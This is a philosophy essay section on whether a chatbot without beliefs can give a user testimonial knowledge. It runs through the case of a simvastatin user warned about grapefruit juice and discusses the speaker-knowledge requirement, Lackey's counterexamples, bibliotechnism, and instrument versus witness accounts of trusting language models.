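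## Whether a speaker must believe in order to pass on knowledge

It matters whether the believer and the speaker are the same only if a hearer needs a believing speaker in the first place. Step 1 of the argument against the woman's knowledge, the speaker knowledge requirement, implies that she does. Stated exactly, the requirement is that for every speaker S, hearer H and proposition p,

H knows that p on the basis of S's testimony only if S knows that p.

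Meeting the condition isn't enough, because a speaker who knows something can still fail to pass that knowledge on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Quinn, who is so infatuated with his friend Kevin that he believes anything Kevin says. Kevin knows he is moving to Brooklyn and tells Quinn. Quinn arguably doesn't come to know it, because he would have believed Kevin just as firmly even with strong evidence that Kevin was joking.

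Yu (2026), in *Testimonial Knowledge without Speaker Knowledge*, separates the requirement that a speaker know something in order to pass on knowledge of it from milder claims that make it look more obvious than it is. Speakers who know what they assert are the usual source of testimonial knowledge, they are better sources than speakers who don't, and perhaps people should assert only what they know. All of this could be true even if hearers occasionally learned something from a speaker who didn't know it, but a single such case would refute the requirement.

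A weaker version requires knowledge only at the start of a chain of testimony. Jennifer Lackey distinguished the two versions in *Testimonial knowledge and transmission* (1999). Suppose a pharmacologist measures the effect of grapefruit juice on simvastatin and tells a journalist. The journalist doesn't believe the result but reports it anyway, and a reader believes the report. On the strong version, the reader can't know that the juice is dangerous with the drug, because the journalist doesn't know it, but on the weak version the reader can, because the pharmacologist knew it from her own measurements.

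### Why knowledge seems to need a knower

The simplest reason to think a speaker must believe what they say is that people can't pass on knowledge they don't have. In *On Testimony and Transmission*, Carter and Nickel attribute this idea to Robert Audi, who holds that testimonial knowledge is transmitted to hearers and so depends on the speaker's knowing. Tyler Burge gave a similar account in 1993. He held that people are entitled to accept whatever somebody presents to them as true, if they can understand it and have no stronger reason to reject it, because it comes from a rational source. On his account, testimony preserves a claim's existing justification without adding to it. This supports requiring a rational source somewhere behind the claim, but that source needn't be the speaker.

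Elizabeth Fricker argued in 2006 that knowledge gained by trusting a speaker is always second-hand. In Yu's account of her reasoning, a hearer who trusts a speaker takes her to be expressing something she knows. If the speaker doesn't know it, the hearer's trust rests on a mistake. This fits a customer who trusts her pharmacist, but it fits a pupil less well, since he may be relying on the school and the textbook as much as on the teacher. Fricker's claim covers only knowledge gained through trust in a speaker, which leaves open whether people can learn from what somebody says in other ways.

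The requirement also seems to rule out luck. Suppose a stranger who has never heard of simvastatin tosses a coin to decide whether to call grapefruit juice dangerous or safe, and it comes up "dangerous". If the woman believes him, her belief is true, but it could just as easily have been false. A speaker who knows isn't right by luck, so a hearer who believes her isn't either. Yu considers this the most important motivation for the requirement, but points out that it works only if nothing except the speaker's knowledge can rule out luck. Something else apparently can, since a stranger who reads the warning aloud from the drug's label isn't right by luck either, even if he doesn't believe it.

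### Three speakers who do not know

Lackey's best-known counterexample is Stella, a devout Christian who teaches nine-year-olds. Stella believes in creationism purely on faith and admits that the scientific evidence is overwhelmingly against her. She thinks she should teach whatever the evidence best supports rather than impose her religion on her pupils. She consults good library books, prepares careful notes and tells the class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. The pupils believe her and never learn what she thinks. Stella doesn't know that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*, because she doesn't believe it, but it would be odd to deny that her pupils now know it.

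The second speaker, Bertha, has a neurological condition that makes her lie about what she sees, and her perception is also faulty. When she sees a deer, she believes it is a horse, but she lies and says that she saw a deer. Both faults are consistent, so her statements are reliable although her beliefs are not. If, for illustration, each fault operated this way 95 per cent of the time, independently of the other, she would correctly report at least 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90 per cent, of the deer she saw. Someone who believed her without knowing of her condition would seem to learn that there was a deer. Bertha would have said something different if a different animal had been in front of her, so Yu seems wrong to say that she speaks the truth only by accident.

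In the Stanford Encyclopedia's version of the third case, an optometrist gives Persia eye drops and warns her that her vision will be unreliable for three hours. He is an excellent source, but the drops happen not to affect her vision. Persia ignores the warning, sees a badger in the car park and believes what she sees. Later she tells her friend Fred about the badger. The optometrist's warning is a defeater for Persia's belief, so she doesn't know there was a badger. Fred has never heard about the drops and has good reason to trust Persia, so he seems to know there was one.

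Together, the cases suggest that a speaker can lack belief, sincerity or justification and still give a hearer knowledge. Lackey concludes that a hearer's gaining knowledge depends on whether the speaker's statements are reliable, which is the *statement view*. Persia and Bertha are also each the first link in their chains, so if their hearers know, the weaker version of the requirement fails too.

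Yu thinks that the badger case is the most damaging of the three and the liar the least, because a liar so plainly abuses the practice of testimony. The ranking is different for chatbots, because Persia believes what she says. Someone persuaded by her case could give up the requirement and still hold that a hearer gains testimonial knowledge only from a speaker who *believes* what they say. If language models believe nothing, this weaker requirement is enough to show that the woman gains no testimonial knowledge from one. Defending the woman's knowledge while granting that chatbots have no beliefs requires a case in which the speaker lacks the belief, so the defense depends mostly on Stella's case.

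### What defenders of the requirement say

Some defenders deny that the pupils know. Audi argues that if the pupils rely only on Stella's word, they don't know, because she would teach whatever the school required, true or false, and they could easily have ended up with a false belief. If they also have reason to think teachers at their school teach only what is true, they do know, but partly because of that reason, and so not purely by testimony.

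Peter Graham replies that almost no classroom knowledge would then be testimonial, although the classroom is one of the clearest places to find testimonial knowledge. Audi's first alternative also misdescribes Stella. She teaches evolution because she has looked at what the evidence supports, so she isn't likely to teach just anything.

Fred's knowledge is easier to challenge, because he would doubt that there was a badger if he heard about the optometrist's warning. But the warning was mistaken, and if he learned that too, he would stop doubting. One could also say that Persia knew about the badger all along and was merely unreasonable to keep believing in it. That would preserve the requirement, but it would mean accepting that people can know things that are unreasonable for them to believe.

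Other defenders deny that the speaker is testifying. Carter and Nickel describe Rupert, who has laryngitis and a faulty router. His eight-year-old son phones the internet company for him and repeats the instructions without understanding them, and Rupert fixes the router. A defender can say that the boy only relayed the message, like an answering machine, and that the company's employee was the one testifying. Sebastian Kletzl argues that Stella is really saying that *according to the experts* humans evolved from *Homo erectus*, and she does know that the experts say this. He compares her to someone lecturing on a dialogue of Plato's, who often drops the words "Plato says" but is still understood to be reporting Plato. Carter and Nickel answer that pupils in a science class take Stella to be telling them about humans, and that she knows this and doesn't correct them.

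The most popular reply is that the pupils' knowledge comes from someone before Stella. Paul Faulkner accepts that Stella doesn't know and that her pupils do, but he says she passes on what others know, such as the biologists whose books she read. He therefore gives up the strong version of the requirement and keeps the weak one.

Carter and Nickel built a case to block this reply. A theory in physics predicts a particle that nobody has observed, and observing it would be compelling evidence against a religious doctrine. One of three brilliant physicists who hold the doctrine runs an experiment to show that the particle won't appear, but it does. She submits the result to *Nature*, and the other two, as referees, repeat the experiment and confirm it. None of the three can bring herself to believe it. Stella reads the article and teaches the result in an optional physics course, though she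 doesn't believe it either. Her students seem to learn that the particle exists, even though nobody before them believed it and so nobody before them knew it.

The case is contrived, but it isolates why the students' belief is well supported. The experiments were good, and they would have been no better if the physicists had accepted the results.

Burge responded to such cases in 2013 by saying that the chain as a whole can have knowledge that none of its members has. He compares this to long proofs and scientific explanations that no single person fully understands. Carter and Nickel worry that this response is dogmatic, and Burge does seem to credit the chain with knowledge mainly because the hearer has to get it from somewhere. The particle case also differs from a large scientific collaboration, where each member at least believes her own part, because every member of the chain has considered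 the conclusion and rejected it.

### Whether a chatbot is like Stella

Baggio argues in *Counter-closure principles in the age of complex software systems* that the conclusion about Stella also applies to AI. The strong version of the requirement is the counter-closure principle for testimony. Under the corresponding principle for inference, anyone who knows a conclusion solely by inferring it from a premise must know the premise.

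The principle about inference also has counterexamples. A man with a meeting at 7 p.m. looks at his expensive watch, reads 2:58 and concludes that he isn't late. The time is 2:57. His premise is false, so he doesn't know it, but he still knows that he isn't late. Baggio's explanation is that if the man found out that the exact time was wrong, he could still reason from its being *about* 2:58. By contrast, a student sees a classmate, Nogot, driving a Ford and infers that somebody in the class owns one. Somebody does, but it is another classmate, Havit. If she found out that Nogot's car was borrowed, she would have no reason left for her conclusion. So knowledge can come from a premise that nobody knows, and whether it does depends on how easily the conclusion could have been wrong.

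Baggio's AI example is HealthBot-X, an imagined medical system without beliefs. Tom has had muscle weakness, pain and bouts of paralysis for five years, and no specialist can explain them. His partner enters his symptoms, scans and history into the system, which suggests stiff-person syndrome, a rare neurological disorder, and recommends an antibody test. Tom's doctors form their beliefs about his condition from this output, confirm the diagnosis and treat him successfully. Baggio holds that the case has the same structure as Stella's. In both, a receiver has a basis for accepting a sender's message, believes it, and gains knowledge or understanding. Baggio adds that Stella's pupils would still learn about evolution if HealthBot-X took over her class, and concludes that a sender's competence as a source depends on its role among reliable practices, whatever it believes. To the objection that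 an AI system can't testify at all, Baggio replies that we can judge it by how well it performs its function, as we judge a heart by how well it pumps.

The grapefruit warning is a better example than the diagnosis, because the chatbot states it flatly and the woman acts on it without testing her blood. In the diagnosis case, the system says only that Tom *might* have the syndrome. Before the antibody test, his doctors know at most that the possibility deserves checking, and after it they can rely on the result. Baggio answers, perhaps rightly, that the doctors already had a first, basic understanding before the test.

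A larger difficulty is that Stella's reliability depends on other things she believes. She doesn't believe that humans evolved from *Homo erectus*, but she believes, and knows, that the evidence overwhelmingly supports it, which is why she says it and can be relied on to say such things. The physicists, too, know what their instruments recorded. Carter and Nickel's list of what their cases have in common includes a speaker who has information that could count as evidence for the claim. So a defender of the requirement could weaken it again and say that a speaker needn't believe what she says, provided she knows something that makes it a good thing to say. A chatbot with no beliefs at all would fail even this weaker requirement, though Stella meets it.

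Bertha is a counterexample to this condition too. She believes she saw a horse and wants to mislead, and neither the belief nor the wish gives her any reason to think that "deer" is true. If her hearers know that it was a deer, a speaker needs no relevant knowledge of any kind. But many people will be less sure that Bertha's hearers know than that Stella's pupils do, which may show that their judgment about the pupils depended on Stella's good sense.

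We can test this by imagining a teacher without Stella's good sense, who has no interest in evidence and says whatever wins the parents' approval. The parents at her school happen to be biologists, so she teaches evolution accurately. Do her pupils know that humans evolved from *Homo erectus*? If she would drop the subject as soon as a few creationist families moved in, their claim to knowledge looks weak. If biologists have run the school for decades and approve only lessons they have checked, it looks much stronger. Her motives are the same in both cases, but approval depends more reliably on the truth in the second. Chatbots resemble this teacher more than they resemble Stella, since developers train them partly on what raters prefer.

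Lackey also explains why the statements in her cases are reliable. Stella reads good books, Bertha's two faults cancel out, and Persia's eyes work normally. The hearers don't know these explanations and don't need to, but without them no reader would be confident that the hearers have knowledge. Baggio stipulates that HealthBot-X is reliable. For an actual chatbot, someone has to find out whether it is reliable about drug interactions, and whether whatever makes it reliable about well-known interactions also works for obscure ones. The analogy with Stella therefore removes a reason for denying that the woman has knowledge, but showing that she has it would also require these facts about her chatbot.

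### Whether the knowledge belongs to the people who wrote the training text

Someone who accepts the weak version can say that the woman knows about the juice without saying that the chatbot knows or believes anything. The warnings in its training text originated with pharmacologists who knew about the interaction. Perhaps she knows because the pharmacologists did, and the chatbot only passed their message on, as Rupert's son did with his.

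Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, examine *bibliotechnism*, the view that a language model is a cultural technology like a library or a photocopier. It passes on what people have written and has no beliefs, desires or intentions of its own. If so, its words must get their meaning from the words it learned from. For example, the word "Shakespeare" in a photocopied biography refers to the poet because it is causally connected to the word the biographer wrote. Nobody needs to supervise the copying, since the copy would still be about Shakespeare if a loose page blew into a broken photocopier that was running by accident.

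Models mostly write new sentences, though, so Lederman and Mahowald have to explain how a sentence that nobody wrote could get its meaning from people. They start with a program that picks single words at random from human text. Each word keeps its meaning, but if the program happened to print "Shakespeare was born in 1564", that would be a fluke, like a sentence the wind had blown into the sand. Next they consider a program that replaces every name in a human sentence with another, and so might print "Barack Obama was born in 1564". This sentence is new and false but meaningful, because the program reliably preserves the original's form. They argue that a language model reliably preserves *intelligibility*. A model trained on intelligible text writes intelligible text, and one trained on gibberish would write gibberish.

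This explains how the chatbot's words could have meaning, but passing on knowledge takes more. The program that swaps names passes on meaning perfectly but turns truths into falsehoods. Lederman and Mahowald offer a rough test for whether a process is sensitive to some property of its input: its output should have the property exactly when its input does. For knowledge, one could apply the same test to what the sources say about the subject. If the chatbot would have called the juice harmless had the leaflets done so, it was passing on what the pharmacologists found. If it would have warned the woman anyway, out of a general tendency to be cautious about food and drugs, the pharmacologists' testimony didn't produce the answer, even though they knew it was true.

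So the chain reply may well succeed for the famous warning. It explains the woman's knowledge much as we would explain the knowledge of someone who read a photocopied leaflet. It also implies that the chatbot needs no beliefs, because it is a channel rather than a speaker.

The reply faces a problem when a model combines its sources. Suppose one paper reports that the enzyme CYP3A4 breaks down a new drug, another reports that grapefruit juice blocks CYP3A4, and nobody has connected the two findings. A patient asks a chatbot about the drug, and it tells him to avoid grapefruit juice because the juice could raise the level of the drug in his blood. The claim is true, but no author knew it. Words can inherit their meanings one at a time from many authors, but what people know are whole claims. So on the weak version of the requirement, the patient doesn't know this claim either.

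Burge's collective knowledge covers the two halves, since a different author knew each, but somebody also has to take the step from them to the conclusion, and here only the network did. If the network has no beliefs, nobody in the chain has drawn the conclusion. That step can go wrong even when both premises are true. From "grapefruit juice interacts with some statins" and "pravastatin is a statin", a careless reasoner could conclude that people on pravastatin should avoid the juice, which is bad advice. The authors' knowledge can't explain why a model combines the two halves correctly and avoids the pravastatin mistake, so something about the model has to explain it.

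A library and a librarian differ in this way. A reader who finds both papers on the shelf has to work out the answer herself, whereas a good librarian who had read them could tell her.

Baggio's example of a system that goes beyond its sources is AlphaFold. Google DeepMind used it to predict protein structures that followed in principle from known physics but that biologists had long been unable to work out. Baggio concludes that such systems can start new chains of knowledge. AlphaFold doesn't present its results in conversation, but if a chatbot reported an equally new result, a defender of the chain reply could not trace it to an earlier knower.

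Lederman and Mahowald themselves identify new names as a limit to bibliotechnism. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a name for that person and state true facts under the new name. It described "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the reaction that followed the Terror. The name evidently refers to Robespierre, but presumably nobody had used it for him before, so it can't have inherited this reference from the training text. The facts may still come from historians' knowledge. In their second example, a model draws a new picture out of typed characters, names its parts and describes them. This description can't come from anyone's earlier knowledge of the picture, because the picture didn't exist until the model drew it.

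Lederman and Mahowald consider whether the new name's reference might still come from people's intentions, such as those of the model's creators, the user who wrote the prompt or the reader. They find problems with each option. They think "Marion Starlight" would still refer to Robespierre if a program that strings words together at random had produced the same prompt, though no user had intended anything. They find the appeal to the reader the most promising, but anyone who makes it has to explain why words in the sand mean nothing when a reader would understand them just as easily. They think the simpler explanation is that the model intends the name to stand for Robespierre, and that interpretationists should count this as evidence that the model has beliefs and intentions. They add that anyone who gives interpretationism some chance of being right should also become somewhat more confident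 that the model has them.

The chain reply therefore fails where the evidence for belief is better. When a chatbot repeats what many people have written, their knowledge may be enough for the user to gain knowledge, and the chatbot's own states hardly matter. When it says something new and true, a user who relies on it gains no testimonial knowledge, gains it from a network that knows, or gains it from a source that doesn't know. Anyone who accepts either version of the requirement has to choose between the first two options.

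### Reliable statements without belief

The statement view allows the third option, so the question about belief matters much less. The woman can learn from the chatbot if its statements about drugs are reliable and she has whatever reasons for trust a hearer needs. Graham requires even less of the source. In his view, a message must carry the information that something is so, which means roughly that the message wouldn't have occurred if it weren't so. Even wind in the trees could meet this condition if it sounded like a certain sentence only when that sentence was true.

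A truth-tracking state inside the model could still explain *why* the model's statements are reliable, even if the state isn't a belief. Whenever there is a deer in front of Bertha, she is in the same internal state, and that state makes her say "deer". The state is the belief that she is looking at a horse, so it isn't a belief in what she says. If her hearers learn from her, they do so because the state responds to deer and makes her report them. A state in a network could explain reliability in the same way even if it failed every further condition on belief, for example because the network had no stable aims or because the state's function was to predict text.

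The explanation matters because two chatbots can be equally accurate on the questions people usually ask and very different on others. Suppose that one chatbot warns against every combination of drug and food. Another relies on an internal state that is active for 95 per cent of the dangerous combinations and 5 per cent of the harmless ones, and it gives a warning whenever the state is active. The table gives the share of their warnings that would be correct (all the figures are invented):

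| | Users ask about 100 combinations, 80 of them dangerous | Users ask about 100 combinations, 10 of them dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Warns against everything | 80% | 10% |
| Relies on the state | 99% | 68% |

If people ask mostly about combinations they have already heard are risky, both chatbots look fairly reliable. The first chatbot would give the same warnings whatever the facts were, and on Graham's account those warnings carry no information about any particular drug. If a researcher showed that a truth-tracking state governed the second chatbot's answers, that would be a reason to expect it to do better than the first on drugs nobody had yet checked.

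Lackey's wording leaves it unclear how far this helps chatbots. On her view, as Carter and Nickel report it, a speaker's statements are reliable because of the speaker's competence. A truth-tracking state could supply that competence if it means only a stable connection between what a source says and what is true. But if competence means a skill that somebody exercises in order to get things right, as Stella does in the library, the state alone isn't enough, and the dispute about whether models have aims becomes relevant again.

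### When the speaker's belief is the hearer's reason

Some philosophers think the speaker's mind plays a much more direct part, and some of them hold that hearers inherit the speaker's evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes an objection. Two detectives investigate a theft from a restaurant. One has excellent evidence that Steph did it alone, and the other that Seth did it alone. Each tells the owner only that there was exactly one thief. She seems justified in believing this, especially as they agree. But if she had inherited all their evidence, half of it would point to Steph and half to Seth, and together it would not support the claim that there was exactly one thief.

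Munro (2022), in *Mental Imagery and the Epistemology of Testimony*, argues instead that the speaker's belief can itself be the *basis* of the hearer's, meaning the reason that causes her to hold it. Philosophers more often say that the basis is something in the hearer's own mind, such as her belief that the speaker said so. In Munro's example, Oliver hears a crash and finds a broken vase and a startled cat running out of the kitchen. He pictures the scene as he tells his wife Esther that the cat knocked the vase over, and she pictures it as she listens. Psychologists have found that people understand a story less well while holding an unrelated image in mind, which suggests that picturing a scene is part of understanding the words. Munro argues that Esther understands Oliver and comes to believe him in a single step, so his belief leads to hers without a separate belief about what he said.

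Munro claims this only for some cases, and a warning about an enzyme is not much like the case of a cat on a table. But if the view applied to the woman and her chatbot, reliable statements alone would not give her belief the same basis as Esther's. If the chatbot had no beliefs, her belief could not rest on one of them, and she would have to rely on something in her own mind, such as what she knew about chatbots. If the state behind the warning were a belief, it could be her reason for avoiding the juice, even though she had never heard of activations. A state that merely tracked the truth would cause her belief in just the same way. Whether it could also be her reason depends on whether a reason has to be something that somebody believes.

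## Whether we learn from a model as from a witness or as from an instrument

The woman taking simvastatin could take the chatbot's word that she should avoid grapefruit juice, as she would take a pharmacist's, or she could treat the warning as a reading, like the number on a thermometer. She would avoid the juice either way, but she would need different reasons for relying on the warning. Someone who takes a pharmacist's word assumes that he is honest as well as competent, while relying on a thermometer involves no assumption about honesty. Even if a source needs only to produce reliable statements, as the statement view holds, we still have to explain what entitles a hearer to rely on them.

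### What the hearer needs

Reductionists think a user needs positive reasons to consider a chatbot reliable. Elizabeth Fricker defends a demanding version of this view, which DuVall applies to language models. Fricker thinks a hearer who presumes a speaker trustworthy is gullible. The hearer should ask why the speaker said what she did, and believe her only if the best explanation is that she was sincere and competent. If a friend reports seeing a flying saucer, she may be joking, she may be mistaken, or she may really have seen one. People decide which partly by her manner and partly by what they already know about her.

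On this view, the woman has some reason to believe the chatbot about simvastatin if she has asked it about a dozen medicines and compared its answers with the leaflets, but hardly any if this is her first question. A strict reductionist would add that leaflets are testimony too, so she has only checked one source against another, and that she can't measure the simvastatin in her own blood. But this standard would also rule out most of what she has learned from pharmacists, so the problem isn't specific to chatbots.

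Under anti-reductionism, or non-reductionism, she may believe the answer unless she has a reason to doubt it. DuVall takes an argument for this view from Christopher Insole. People plainly gain knowledge from testimony, but they usually can't confirm independently that a speaker is trustworthy. So they must have a right to believe what they hear without that confirmation. To answer the charge of gullibility, Sanford Goldberg and David Henderson add that hearers must stay alert for signs that something is wrong.

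Insole's argument doesn't carry over easily to chatbots. Denying that people gain knowledge from each other would mean giving up most of history and geography, but denying that they gain it from chatbots would mean giving up only what they had learned from chatbots, and whether that is knowledge is the point in dispute. An anti-reductionist could still say that the woman may believe the chatbot because its sentences look to her like a person's. But she learned to notice warning signs by dealing with people, and a chatbot doesn't hesitate or look away when it is wrong.

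### A credible expert but a poor witness

DuVall reaches a surprising conclusion: a language model can be a credible expert but not a credible ordinary testifier.

For expertise, DuVall uses a definition from Thomas Grundmann. An expert on a subject has more evidence about it than most people, reasons from that evidence more reliably than they do, and is competent as a result. Models can meet this definition on some subjects, and DuVall cites studies in which they outperformed human chemists on certain problems. But laypeople also need to recognise an expert when they meet one. DuVall collects eleven signs of credible expertise from the literature and argues that a model could show eight of them:

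- agreement with the consensus
- approval from other experts
- a good track record
- skill at teaching
- caution outside its subject
- awareness of gaps in its knowledge
- consistency
- the ability to tell similar cases apart

Models do badly on the other three. They pick up biases from their training text, and they don't belong to the scientific community. They can answer any objection instantly, but this isn't evidence of expertise, because they would do so whether or not they were right.

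DuVall then argues that the same model fails as an ordinary witness on three theories of testimony. On Fricker's reductionism, the woman has to judge whether the chatbot is sincere, but it has no tone of voice or posture to judge by. On anti-reductionism, she has a reason for doubt as soon as she thinks about where the answer came from, because she may not want to trust a process that picks tokens by probability. The third theory is Jennifer Lackey's hybrid view, which requires, among other things, a suitable environment. In Lackey's example, Marvin asks a passer-by what city he is in and gets the right answer from Alfred, the only honest person in Smithville. DuVall thinks people who get true answers from chatbots are lucky in a similar way to Marvin, because models are unreliable on so many topics.

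These arguments are hard to reconcile with DuVall's own case for expertise. A good track record is one of the eight signs of an expert, and it is also a reductionist's most ordinary reason for believing a witness. The comparison with Smithville depends on which questions we count. A chatbot might often be wrong about obscure court cases and almost never wrong about common drug labels. If so, the woman was no luckier than someone who asks an honest pharmacist in a town full of dishonest lawyers.

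DuVall suggests that the tension may arise because we judge experts by their results and witnesses by how they reached their answers. Suppose two laboratories make equally accurate predictions, one by careful science and the other by consulting a magic 8-ball, a toy that answers at random. DuVall thinks we should trust the first more. That seems right if we have just encountered them. But if the ball kept being right for years, we would have good evidence that something connected it to the facts, and we would want to look inside it. Researchers who study activations do something similar. If they showed that a truth-tracking state produces the chatbot's answers about drugs, learning where the answers came from would give the woman a reason to trust them instead of a defeater.

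### Why the usual checks work badly

A user who wants positive reasons has to get them from somewhere. Magnus (2025), in *On trusting chatbots*, considers five ways in which people decide whether to believe what they find online, and argues that all of them work badly for chatbots:

| Check | What the woman might do | The problem |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Ask whether the source is an established one | A chatbot has no concern for truth, so it can't be an authority |
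| Style | Notice that the answer reads like a pharmacist's | Training makes a model fluent even where it is wrong |
| Content | Ask whether the claim is plausible | This exposes absurd claims, but a plausible one may be only a guess |
| Calibration | Test the chatbot on drugs she knows about | Being right on one topic reveals little about the next |
| Sampling | Ask several sources | Other chatbots add little, and if she asks better sources, she hardly needs the chatbot |

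Calibration normally works because it would be a coincidence if a source's knowledge ended exactly where the user's did. Magnus found that ChatGPT could explain the argument from inductive risk, a well-known idea about how the consequences of error should affect what scientists accept. But it was often badly wrong about the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, a related idea that only a handful of papers mention by that name. It once credited the thesis to William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis, although neither Popper nor Lewis is in the name. Similarly, a chatbot might be right about every statin the woman knows and wrong about a new one.

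The example comes from a version of ChatGPT current in 2023, and newer models may do better on it. Magnus's point about authority also depends on the claim that a chatbot has a model of discourse but not of the world. Truth directions weaken that claim, since researchers have found them in models trained on ordinary text. A chatbot that searches the web can also link to the drug's label. If the woman opens the link, she can rely on the FDA's authority, and the chatbot has been useful just by finding the page. The problem with calibration remains whenever she doesn't look any further.

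### Relying on an instrument

If a chatbot makes a poor witness, the woman might do better to treat it as an instrument. Freiman (2023) reports in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI* that Goldberg defines an instrument-based belief as one that somebody forms by relying on an instrument's output or "read-out". Somebody who forms a belief from testimony relies instead on a speaker, whom others can assess as a rational and responsible agent.

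Ernest Sosa, as Iizuka summarises him, sets two conditions for learning from an instrument. The instrument must be reliable in the situation, and the user must have some basis for assuming that it is. She might have seen it work many times, or somebody might have told her that it works. Sosa thinks we need no such basis for trusting our senses, which he regards as a gift of evolution. He also thinks testimony itself depends on an instrument, language, because we can't look into other people's minds.

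Under Sosa's conditions, the woman needs roughly the evidence a reductionist would ask for, except evidence of sincerity. She needs evidence that the chatbot is reliable about drugs, such as a published test, but its lack of a face no longer matters. These conditions are still stricter than an anti-reductionist's. Someone using a chatbot for the first time, who has heard nothing about how well it works, has no basis for relying on it as an instrument, though an anti-reductionist might still let her take its word.

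The main objection to the instrument account is that a chatbot produces sentences. Freiman gives the example of the green light on a phone charger. A philosopher studying how we learn from the light would ask whether it works and whether we see it properly, but would pay little attention to the claim that the battery is full. Freiman argues that theories built for lights and gauges neglect both the content of a chatbot's output and the wider network of people and technology behind it.

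Speaking in sentences is at most part of the difficulty, since a thermometer that announces "It is twenty degrees" through a loudspeaker is still a thermometer. The range of subjects is a more serious problem. A thermometer's readings all lie on one scale and come from one mechanism, so testing it at ten temperatures gives us good reason to trust it at an eleventh. A chatbot can produce sentences about any subject, and different mechanisms may produce them. The woman therefore needs evidence that the chatbot is reliable on this kind of question, and even "questions about drugs" may be too broad a kind.

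Iizuka also revises Sosa's first condition, so that an instrument must be *stable* rather than reliable. Its output must vary with the facts in a constant way. The reason for the change is that a clock face isn't true or false until somebody interprets it. Someone who knows that her clock is always ten minutes fast can learn the time from it, but she couldn't if it were sometimes five minutes slow and sometimes four hours fast. If the woman knew that her chatbot always described moderate drug interactions as severe, she could correct for that too.

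### Proposals for a new category

Freiman thinks that learning from a chatbot is neither learning from testimony nor learning from an instrument, and proposes a third category, *technology-based belief*. Such a belief has a non-human source, as with an instrument, but its content comes in sentences, as with testimony. Freiman rejects the idea that a chatbot passes on the collective testimony of everyone who wrote its training text, because those people did not intend to testify to its users. Iizuka objects that Freiman doesn't explain when a technology-based belief is justified, which is what we usually want from a theory of such beliefs.

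Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, goes further. On this account, a person gains knowledge that p from a chatbot by *AI-testimony* if

- the chatbot produces an output that states p, or from which she can infer p,
- an AI generates the output, and an algorithm delivers it with no other human directly involved,
- she experiences it much as she would experience a human's testimony that p, and
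- p is true.

The second condition excludes a defibrillator that plays a recorded instruction to attach the pads, and a phone that reads out a brother's text message. But none of the conditions requires the chatbot to be reliable. A chatbot that decided at random to warn the woman could meet all four, though she would be right only by luck. The definition may pick out an interesting kind of output, but it needs a further condition before we can use it to determine who knows what. DuVall mentions that Jinhua He and Chen Yang have also developed a new account for AI systems, called artificial testimony.

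Iizuka focuses on the recipient rather than the source. Someone who takes an output at face value *regards the source as a testifier*, and someone who uses it to reach a different conclusion *regards the source as an instrument*. People can be instruments in this sense. If a visitor from another planet sees all colours reversed and says that the sky is yellow, a researcher who knows this can infer that the sky is blue. According to a famous story, the investor Joseph Kennedy sold his shares just before the crash of 1929 because a shoeshine boy had advised him to buy some. It might be insulting to treat people this way, but chatbots don't seem to deserve the same respect, and their millions of users can tell each other about their quirks. Iizuka noticed, for instance, that ChatGPT often translated the philosophical term "defeat" into Japanese with a word for losing a match or a lawsuit, and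 a translator who knows this can correct it.

Iizuka's division describes users' behavior better than the older one does. By its standard, the woman regards her chatbot as a testifier because she takes what it tells her at face value. But doing so is an imperfect guide to the reasons she needs. A driver can also take a satnav's announcement that a road is closed at face value while thinking of the satnav as only a device. The woman's view of the chatbot also doesn't determine whether it has beliefs or can answer for its claims, so it doesn't determine whether anybody has testified to her.

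In *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, Bell (2026) doubts that new categories help much. A student might ask several models for an essay on the collapse of the Soviet Union and hand in the best one. Her professor might realise that a model wrote it but still learn something from it about Soviet media. It seems that a theory of AI-testimony should cover this case, but Freiman's definition may exclude it because the student chose the essay.

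Bell recommends treating an AI system *as if* it were a human testifier, in the way that scientists use one system as a model of another. The method comes from Mary Hesse's work on analogy. Suppose we know that one feature of human testifiers produces another. If an AI system has something like the first feature, and we know of no difference that would prevent the same effect, we can expect it to have something like the second. For example, a layperson can choose between two human experts by looking at their track records, their biases and whether other experts agree with them. Bell thinks a layperson can choose between two AI systems in the same way.

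Bell's method works well for track records but less well for agreement. When two pharmacists agree, their agreement is evidence because either could have made a mistake without the other. Two chatbots may have learned from the same mistaken web page, which is why Magnus thinks asking a second one adds little. Bell lists training data among the differences between people and AI systems, and here that difference seems to stop agreement from indicating reliability as it does with people. Bell also lists belief as a difference. So the method can help the woman decide how far to rely on her chatbot, but it can't settle whether she gains testimonial knowledge from it if that depends on whether the chatbot believes what it tells her.

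### When a model guesses

The fact that somebody answers a question at all is often informative, because people who don't know may say so. DuVall argues that this isn't true of models, because they always respond. But models sometimes admit ignorance. Magnus reports that ChatGPT, when asked about the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis without any lead-up, replied that it had no information about it. How far a user can trust the answers a model does give depends heavily on how often it admits ignorance instead of guessing.

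Suppose that two models both answer 80 per cent of questions correctly. On the questions they can't answer correctly, one guesses 59 per cent of the time and the other only 4 per cent (the figures are for illustration). Out of 1,000 questions, each gets 800 right. Of the remaining 200, the first model guesses on 118 and gets them wrong, while the second guesses on only 8. So the first is right in 800 of the 918 answers it gives, or about 87 per cent, and the second in 800 of 808, or about 99 per cent. In general, if c is the proportion of questions a model answers correctly and g is its rate of guessing on the rest, the probability that an answer is right is

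c / (c + g(1 − c)).

The gap widens on harder questions. If both models could answer only 20 per cent of the questions correctly, as might happen with rare drugs, the first would be right in about 30 per cent of its answers and the second in about 86 per cent. But the second would leave far more questions unanswered. Someone who planned to check every answer against a label might reasonably prefer the model that guesses.

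Suppose two such models have exactly the same internal state, which is active when the model can answer a question and inactive when it can't, and a probe reads this state equally well in both. In one model, an inactive state usually leads to "I don't know", while in the other it often doesn't change the output. A researcher would find the two states equally good, yet a user who sees only the answers can be 99 per cent confident in those from the first model and 87 per cent confident in those from the second. What she may believe therefore depends on how the state affects the model's answers, and not only on how well it tracks the truth.

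### Reading a probe instead

Suppose a researcher lets the woman look at the state directly. He runs the sentence "People taking simvastatin should avoid grapefruit juice" through the model, the probe classifies it as true, and she believes it for that reason. She is relying on a device, and nobody has told her anything, so Sosa's conditions apply. The probe must be accurate for statements like this one, and she needs some basis for thinking so, such as its results on statements already known to be true or false.

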